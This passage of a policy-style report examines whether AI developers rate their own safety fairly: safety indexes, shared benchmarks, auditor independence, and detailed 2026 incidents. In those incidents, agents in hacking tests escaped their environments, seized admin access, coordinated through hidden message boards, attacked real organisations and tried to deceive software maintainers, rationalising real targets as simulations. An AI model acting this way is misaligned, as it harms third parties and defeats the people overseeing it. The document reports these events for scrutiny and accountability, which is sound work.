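The grades support Anthropic's claim to be more responsible than its competitors, though more strongly in some areas than others. Going by the letter grades, about three-fifths of its lead over OpenAI comes from governance and information sharing. Both companies got a C+ for assessing risks, though the institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead because it tests more broadly and uses more outside testers. Both got a D+ for "existential safety", which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The panel would probably agree with much of Karnofsky's list of Anthropic's responsible practices, but it doesn't seem to think that Anthropic is much better prepared to prevent a catastrophe.

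The institute found less support for other companies' claims. Musk has stressed his concern about safety, but the institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. It also found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. Safe Superintelligence isn't among the nine companies, which the institute chose mainly for the capable models they have released.

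Anthropic's score barely changed in the year it dropped its pledge to pause. The panel noticed the change, and the institute recommends that Anthropic restore the pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers had the same complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A company can therefore stay at the top of the ranking while the whole industry weakens its promises, although the absolute grades should in principle fall.

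There are several good objections to the index:

- **It rewards openness.** The institute relies mainly on public information and can't verify what companies say. It acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish a secretive company from a careless one, and that it can't assess how well companies protect their models' weights. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be readier to answer, but their answers also gave them a chance to show the panel good practices that outsiders couldn't see.
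- **The panel knew whose evidence it was reading.** The institute chose experts without conflicts of interest, but a good or bad reputation could still have affected their grades. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts agreed or whether the gap of 0.38 between Anthropic and OpenAI depends on one or two of them.
- **The weights are a matter of taste.** Each expert decided how much each piece of evidence counted. One of the headings is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company could do badly on both and still have excellent safeguards.
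- **It grades companies more than models.** eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

The last objection is the most serious for a decision to deploy, because the deployment rule requires an estimate of each system's risk and scores of 2.66 and 2.28 don't provide one. A company that used its grade to justify deploying first would be treating good governance and frank publications as measurements of risk.

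### The same tests on every company's models

Rival developers do not routinely test each other's models. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, called for more of these exchanges, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. But Bowman and colleagues expected them to remain a small part of Anthropic's work because they take so much organising. No full repeat of the earlier exchange seems to have appeared publicly by the end of 2026.

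Anthropic described a study, conducted with researchers from Thinking Machines Lab, that gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 dilemmas. Each dilemma forced a choice between two principles that a model should follow. The models often responded very differently, even those from the same company. This makes it hard to call any company's models safer in general, because the result may depend on the model and principle being tested.

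In September 2026 an OpenAI executive said that his company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three also plan to set up a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common standards could make it easier to compare models, but the companies being compared would write those standards. Much of the testing still took place inside the companies in November 2026, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

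Outsiders have begun to run the same tests on many companies' models. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results for two of them, on reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task) and prompt injection (hiding malicious instructions in material that a model reads).

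| Test | Best result | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, in 25 scenarios | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 4.1%; xAI's Grok 4.7, 50.9%; Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.5%; Anthropic's models close behind; Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |

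With only 25 scenarios, the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% may not mean much, but the gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is too large to dismiss. Some differences between companies' models are therefore real, and a developer that claims to beat a rival on a particular test may be right. But no company came first on both tests. Google had the best model on one and a very poor one on the other, so OpenAI and Google could each publish a truthful table with its own model at the top.

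The tracker's results also depend on the number of attempts. If the 15 attacks were independent, a single attack on Nvidia's model would succeed only about 17% of the time. A developer could therefore make two equally vulnerable models look very different by reporting the results of one attack on its own model and 15 on its rival's.

Gray Swan isn't completely independent of the companies it tests. It developed 12 other safety tests jointly with Nvidia, though it says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Nvidia's models did badly on both tests in the table's two categories, which suggests that the partnership didn't bias the results in Nvidia's favour.

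Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index that month. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, and scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a model can't win by refusing everything. Like most of Gray Swan's tests, it provides little evidence about whether a developer could keep control of a much more capable system, and losing control is the danger that matters most in the deployment rule.

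Outside testers also need adequate access and the freedom to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators may say, though Anthropic says this is not true of all its discussions. After the 2025 exchange, OpenAI thought that bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute could help standardise the software for such comparisons. The institute ran its own tests in July 2026.

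Running the same tests on every model would show which one does better on them. To measure a developer's bias as well, someone would have to vary the graders. A third party could collect answers from two companies' models and have both companies' staff and neutral graders score the same answers for safety. The results might look like this, with invented scores out of ten:

| Graders | A's model | B's model | A's lead |
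|---|---|---|---|
| A's staff | 8.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 |
| Neutral graders | 7.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| B's staff | 6.5 | 7.5 | −1.0 |

The neutral graders' scores suggest that A's model is slightly safer, by half a point. A's staff overstate that lead by 1.5 points, and B's staff are biased by the same amount in favour of their own model. The 2025 exchange couldn't produce such a table, because the companies used different tests and no neutral group graded the answers.

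Repeating the grading with the companies' names removed would help explain the gap. If A's staff then gave their model a lead of only half a point, seeing the company's name had caused the bias. If the lead was still two points, they might have recognised the model's style, or they might sincerely define safety as what their company trains its models to do.

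## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had to explain how their models had got into other organisations' computer systems. Their explanations are useful evidence of how the companies judge themselves when the news is bad. The incidents began in tests that developers run to measure the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The testers had switched off some safeguards to find out how much the models could do.

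| What happened | When | When the tester found out | Who noticed first | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Claude models got into the systems of three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic | 30 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into third parties' systems | January | August | Anthropic | 9 September |
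| Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol targeted real people and organisations in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 25–28 July | 28 July | AISI | 4 August |

Hugging Face announced the first break-in without knowing who was behind it and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents nine days after it began. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three incidents and about seven months to find the one from January.

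Developers already had reason to expect something like this. In May, METR had published a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which summarises it, reports that METR analysed 44 incidents of AI misbehaviour. METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without their developer's permission.

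### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI dated the warnings that its staff had received before the breach.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | One team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | Security staff had traced suspicious activity on the internal network to agents in a hacking test | Let the test run |
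| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store | Took the store offline, made fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach by an AI agent | Asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | Login details that its agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

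Much of this was a failure to put facts together. The security staff who investigated the alert on 27 June knew that agents were messaging one another. The leaders responsible for handling incidents were still unaware of this on 5 and 6 July, according to OpenAI, so they couldn't have interpreted it in their own favour.

The decisions to let the test run on 27 June and to resume testing on 7 July are harder to explain this way. Both times, staff knew that agents had gone beyond their limits and decided it was safe to carry on. Within a day of the second decision, agents got back onto the internet. In the deployment rule's terms, OpenAI had underestimated *a*, the risk from its own system. Staff had a reason to find the fixes convincing, because stopping would have held up the company's research. But engineers with nothing at stake might have found them convincing too.

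On 17 July, after reading that an unknown AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer that might have been a victim. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had removed its own agents from a system they had taken over. The message may reflect a flattering view of itself, or the people who wrote it may only have known little about the earlier incident. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents three days later, after its monitoring had raised an alarm about something else, so it might well have traced the breach even if Hugging Face had not disclosed it.

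Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing warning signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In its summary, OpenAI also called the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which is more damaging than calling them an accident or the result of a faulty test.

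Other parts of OpenAI's account are more flattering to the company. It described its test set-up under a heading that such evaluations "were conducted in a secure environment", although it then explained over several pages how agents had got out of that environment. Its description of the main model also changed. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 21 July that the models involved included one that was "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol and had not yet been released. By late August, OpenAI was calling this model a research prototype, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that it had never intended to release.

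OpenAI also added to its public account that its forthcoming model, Astra, was not involved, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The statement is accurate but covers only Astra itself. According to the technical report, a model from the same family, with different final training, regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July. OpenAI released Astra in early September, so it had a commercial reason to distinguish the two models. Lawyers also helped with its response. These additions look more like claims made for advantage than self-serving bias, though OpenAI may simply have been correcting a hasty first account.

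### Anthropic's first explanation and its second

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), contains the clearest comparison that either company made with its rival. In it, Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed ways in which its own incidents were "quite different". By the time Anthropic published a fuller assessment on 9 September, after experiments on the models involved, most of these differences looked weaker.

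| What Anthropic wrote on 30 July | How it looked by 9 September |
|---|---|
| It had found its incidents in a proactive review, and the affected organisations had not noticed them | The review had missed a fourth incident, from January |
| OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, while Claude had used a connection left open by mistake | Still true |
| The incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment | Anthropic withdrew this and found two kinds of misalignment |
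| Its newest model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real | When Anthropic reran the incident, the model usually carried on |

The review was proactive in the sense that no victim had complained, but Anthropic started it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic could just as truthfully have chosen a comparison that favoured OpenAI, such as that OpenAI had traced its breach within days while Anthropic had taken months. The difference that still holds, that OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier, is also ambiguous. It makes the agents look more dangerous, but it also means that OpenAI at least had a barrier in place.

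Anthropic missed the fourth incident in its July review because its search of about 141,000 records left out a set of tests that also had internet access. The company later widened the search to 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

The explanation that Anthropic withdrew was a judgement, and Anthropic already had much of the evidence against it in July. In its first post, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on, and that Mythos 5 had noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. Mythos 5 then talked itself out of this conclusion, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Anthropic nonetheless wrote that its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations.

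Anthropic changed its mind because of experiments on Mythos 5. Its researchers restarted the model at various points in the incident and altered the evidence in front of it. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of the evidence without the task that had led up to them, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Babcock and colleagues found a similar difference between negotiators who learned their role before reading the file and those who learned it afterwards.

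Anthropic called this fault "biased reasoning" and defined it as selectively interpreting evidence in ways that justify one's actions. Anthropic's July account had a similar fault, because the company had accepted the explanation most favourable to Claude. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. One kind of monitoring software made the same mistake when Anthropic tried it on the records of the Mythos 5 incident, and concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

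Anthropic attributed the error to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, and it published within six days of finding them. Haste can explain the mistakes, but not why the important ones favoured its own models. One correction did make an Anthropic model look better. Opus 4.7 had looked the worst of the three models in July, but later experiments showed that it attacked much less often when there were clues that it lacked permission. Anthropic had also tentatively suggested in July that its more advanced models behaved better, but by September it was most worried about Mythos 5, which was newer than Opus 4.7.

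Anthropic's staff appear to have sincerely believed the company's first account. Six weeks after the July list, Anthropic withdrew its best excuse and published the record of its most embarrassing incident, which a company acting only for advantage would have had little reason to do. The list alone could also have come from a company that wanted only to look better than its competitor, and Nolan (2026), reporting on the disclosure for Fortune, called OpenAI Anthropic's "bitter rival". If the staff did believe the first account, it is the best example of self-serving bias in the summer's events.

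That reading is still uncertain, because Anthropic knew outsiders would check its work. It was already discussing a review with METR in July, and it found the fourth incident while gathering records for METR. It corrected itself before METR had reported anything, but after it had reason to expect METR to find the same problems. METR has since received much wider access to the company, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

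Anthropic made another comparison on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its researchers had deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems in ways that resembled other companies' incidents, while several of Anthropic's publicly available models did not behave as badly. Anthropic gave much of the credit to its own work on removing such tasks. Nine days later it reported that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of simulated reruns of a hacking test like the ones in its incidents. The two results came from different simulations and don't contradict each other, but the first alone would have given too favourable an impression of Claude.

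### Why the companies' risk statements gave so little warning

Anthropic had warned about this kind of behaviour in general terms. According to hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which includes notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described that earlier model in April as its best-aligned so far and also as the one that posed the greatest risk from misalignment. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and people tend to supervise it less. Anthropic also called models "reckless" when they ignored obvious limits on their actions. A company with a simple bias in its own favour would be unlikely to describe its models this way.

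But the April warning did not lead Anthropic to look for the incidents that had already happened or were about to happen. Its August Risk Report, which assessed its models as of 15 July, raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Nine days after that date, Anthropic found the first three incidents in its own records. The January and April incidents could not have influenced the assessment, because nobody at the company knew about them yet.

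Honest testing could easily have missed this behaviour. Anthropic's July review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. A safety team reading 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in.

However, the behaviour was common under the right conditions. A few runs of a simulated test that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution would probably have revealed it in Mythos 5. Anthropic admitted that it had never tried such a test before releasing a model. A team that trusts its model may not think of the situations in which the model would behave worst, so motivated reasoning could affect which tests it builds, but an ordinary lack of imagination would have the same result.

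OpenAI's case shows another gap in these statements. Companies publish system cards with the models they release, but a prototype deployed inside OpenAI was responsible for most of the Hugging Face breach. Customers and critics had no published assessment of that deployment to examine.

Anthropic also corrected and criticised itself without any public scandal. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, it changed a passage to make clear that its test attacks had targeted only one key component of its monitoring system. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses lapses that the company disclosed in August, including training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and letting unmonitored agents run with access to sensitive resources. These admissions are good evidence that Anthropic does not hide everything that makes it look careless, but weaker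 evidence about whether it judges the seriousness of such lapses fairly. In October, METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment, but it based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI, a government body with no AI model to sell, had the same problem a few days after OpenAI's announcement. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. They gave the agents open internet access and switched off the software that normally blocks dangerous hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and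 deceive its maintainers, one of whom rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Counting actions exaggerates the difference between the two models, because one agent's sustained effort produced most of the actions. Counting runs is fairer. If both models were equally likely to misbehave and every run was independent, a split at least as uneven as nine runs to one would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

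But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. If five of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only for this reason, that would leave four runs against one, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. Some prompts were also faulty and led the agent to think it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. This may have affected one model more than the other, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

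There is therefore reasonable but not conclusive evidence that Mythos 5 was more prone to such actions than GPT-5.6 Sol in this exercise. Anthropic's later experiments support this conclusion, since Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models tested. The exercise's results don't support a ranking of all seven models, because the other five averaged only about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in 10% of runs would complete nine without incident 39% of the time.

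There is even less support for ranking the two companies. A different OpenAI model had caused most of the damage at Hugging Face two weeks earlier, so GPT-5.6 Sol's better record is weak evidence of how carefully OpenAI trains its models. AISI warned that it had seen only a small number of events, under very specific conditions, and could not say how likely they were elsewhere. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that on the same day a second testing organisation announced further incidents involving the two companies' models.

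AISI's experience is also evidence against blaming the companies' mistakes entirely on self-interest. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admitted that it did not revisit this decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to stop an agent during the exercise. OpenAI and Anthropic made much the same errors, but AISI had no product launch to protect. It did have a reputation to protect, and in the same report it described itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices".

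AISI wrote that it had not anticipated how severe the behaviour would be. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) disagreed that it was surprising, because he thought attacks on real targets were to be expected from agents with internet access and without their usual restrictions. He was writing after the event and after two similar disclosures, so it was much easier for him to see the attacks as predictable than it was for the people who had planned the tests.

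### Pauses before and after outside pressure

The companies' decisions to stop work are the best evidence against a simple explanation based on bias, because stopping costs money and causes delays. The strength of this evidence depends partly on whether outsiders were already watching.

| When | What the company stopped | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training | Its own staff noticed signs of cheating |
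| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | Its own checks could not keep up with the number of new tasks |
| 20–25 July | OpenAI stopped the hacking tests, then all training and use of the prototype | Hugging Face's announcement and an internal alert |
| 23 July | Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests | OpenAI's announcement |
| After 30 July | Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and some riskier training for several weeks | Its own announcement of the incidents |

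Anthropic's decisions in February and April came before any of the summer's announcements. During the April freeze it found problems in more than 10% of its models' training tasks and put those tasks back only after fixing them. That spring it also reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. A company confident of its own safety would probably not have done all this. Fixing the tasks also had a commercial benefit, because a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks is a worse product. This evidence comes from Anthropic's own account, which it published at the end of August, when it badly needed to show that it had been careful.

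The same account describes what looks like motivated reasoning. Anthropic's software had flagged some training tasks as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use for longer than they should have. Reviewers under pressure to keep training on schedule would have had a reason to doubt the software. However, Anthropic does not explain why they dismissed the warnings, and automatic checks do raise many false alarms. The company has since made warnings harder to dismiss.

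OpenAI's larger pauses all came after the breach was public. It stopped work on the prototype four days after its announcement, and paused other training in August. Before Hugging Face's announcement, it had responded to its agents' misbehaviour by fixing the affected system and resuming the tests within two days. But a break-in at another company is also much more serious than one inside OpenAI, so the timing fits either a response to outside pressure or an honest reassessment.

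OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because it followed the company's own tests. Motivated reasoning could easily have led the company to find fault with those tests instead. But the decision also came after the Hugging Face breach, when another public incident would have done OpenAI much more harm than before. The company may have judged its model more strictly both because it had learned something and because it had more to lose from a mistake.

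### What people inside the companies said afterwards

Some of the harshest judgements came from the companies' own staff. In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him alongside two Anthropic researchers. Jacob Coxon, who was leaving Anthropic, said neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

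These statements are better evidence against bias about absolute risk than against overplacement, though Pachocki and Coxon at least applied the same criticism to both companies. Hubinger added that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", a judgement about his colleagues' intentions.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents and that it was not the only company without one. Until developers have to search their records in the same way and report what they find, the number of incidents each announces will be a poor guide to its safety. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it went back through its records, and a company that had not done so would have had no such incident to report.

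## Outside audits, and who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer can hire an auditor to assess its models neutrally, but the auditor then has a reason to please the developer. In the study by Moore and colleagues, professional auditors became slightly more lenient towards a company just from imagining that they worked for it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens in a real market when companies can no longer choose or pay their auditors.

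### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to both the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

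But the plants chose and paid their auditors, which seems to have undone the safeguards. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities and put a randomly chosen half of them under new rules for two years:

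- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

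The auditors reported much more honestly under the new rules. The table includes figures for dust in chimney gases, where "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| All readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to the engineers | 19% | 14% |

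Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. A reading just below the limit was convenient because it passed without looking suspiciously good. The new rules reduced this kind of reporting but did not end it.

Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new rules, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

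About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. The size of this effect is uncertain, because capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

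The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. An honest audit of an AI company might change much less if nobody has the power to act on it.

The false reports in Gujarat look more like deliberate misreporting for gain than self-serving bias, since an auditor who invents a reading knows it is false. An AI evaluator could instead be sincerely convinced by a friendly company's argument. Assigning auditors at random would still help, because an evaluator who doesn't need to win the next contract has less reason to want a favourable result. Rechecks would also catch errors, deliberate or not, but only where a second team can measure the same thing.

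### Which parts of the reform mattered

Duflo and colleagues cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and rechecks, because they introduced all three together. They had too few plants to test each part alone, and they doubt that some parts would have worked without the others. If auditors had received more money without rechecks, they could have kept it and continued to invent readings. If engineers had rechecked readings but plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still have won business.

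The bonus started a year later, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that paying for accuracy made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for rechecks is weaker. Auditors at plants under the old rules reported more accurately if engineers had recently rechecked one of their plants.

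An AI audit scheme that copies only one or two of these features may therefore not produce Gujarat's results. The table compares five arrangements with the reform.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Random rechecks | Pay for accuracy | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The company | Varies; Anthropic pays one of its evaluators directly | None announced | None announced | Began at Anthropic in October; OpenAI signed agreements in November |
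| White House accord | The company | Left open | None announced | None announced | Signed in September; voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company | Not required | Not required | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The company | The company | Not required | Not required | Bill introduced in 2025 |
| European Commission's evaluations | The Commission | The Commission | Not required | Not required | Powers took effect in August |

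Of the five arrangements, only the European one takes the choice of auditor away from the company, and none pays the auditor for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor, so AI companies that do the same are following a common practice.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic much like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Six companies then signed the White House accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they pledged in it to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A CNBC article, reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), notes that the promises left open how to fund these evaluators, how much access they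 would get and whom they would report to.

Anthropic has since answered some of these questions in its arrangement with METR, the nonprofit that had already reviewed its risk reports. Six METR employees now have company equipment and office space and can use Anthropic's internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as openly as to colleagues. The METR team can't see users' data, legal material or details of the models' architecture (Punto Informatico, *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*).

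Evaluators with less access than METR also have less freedom to publish. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes three tiers:

- METR is alone in the top tier. Anthropic can't veto its findings but can require it to remove certain kinds of information. METR may say publicly what sort of thing it removed.
- Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission.
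- Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's right to describe the redactions lets readers judge how much the published findings leave out. The need for approval in the lowest tier is a serious weakness. If Anthropic approved a flattering review for publication and refused an embarrassing one, the public would see only the flattering one, even if both reviewers had been honest.

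Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But its first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a large consultancy that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work but has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

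Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, so it depends on Anthropic less than a small firm would. But it would still risk a commercial partnership by publishing harsh findings. Under the Gujarat reform, Accenture could have assessed Anthropic only if a lottery had chosen it, and a central fund would have paid its fee.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI picked credible partners but did not deliver the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI said the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord but, Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's pledge. He worries that OpenAI has retreated to the weaker of its two promises, though he hopes this first phase will lead to the stronger one.

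Evaluators inside a company also depend on what its staff feel free to tell them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to the CNBC article. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs may tell evaluators less, so even an unbiased evaluator could reach too favourable a conclusion.

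Because METR is present at both companies, it could examine them by the same method and publish comparable findings. This could help to correct *m*, the factor by which a developer overstates its rival's risk. METR would have to keep each company's secrets from the other, and OpenAI would have to give it enough access for a fair comparison.

### What auditors will check in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. California and New York require developers only to describe how they use outside assessors (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate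 Frontier AI*).

From 2028 each developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent a developer from buying a good report outright, but the developer can still hire somebody else the following year, so an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient. Plants in Gujarat could replace their auditors in the same way.

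The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and assess its internal controls. This is different from judging whether a model is safe, because the developer writes the framework. A company whose framework allows weaker safeguards when a rival is careless could use that exception and still pass the audit. But if OpenAI claimed to have "rigorously" confirmed that a rival's safeguards were weaker, the auditor might ask to see the evidence, and someone outside the company could then examine the claim for the first time.

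The public and the state will see less than the auditor does. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security. The state also gets the redacted version, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full one. The developer must keep a complete copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the full report should at least still exist if there is a later investigation.

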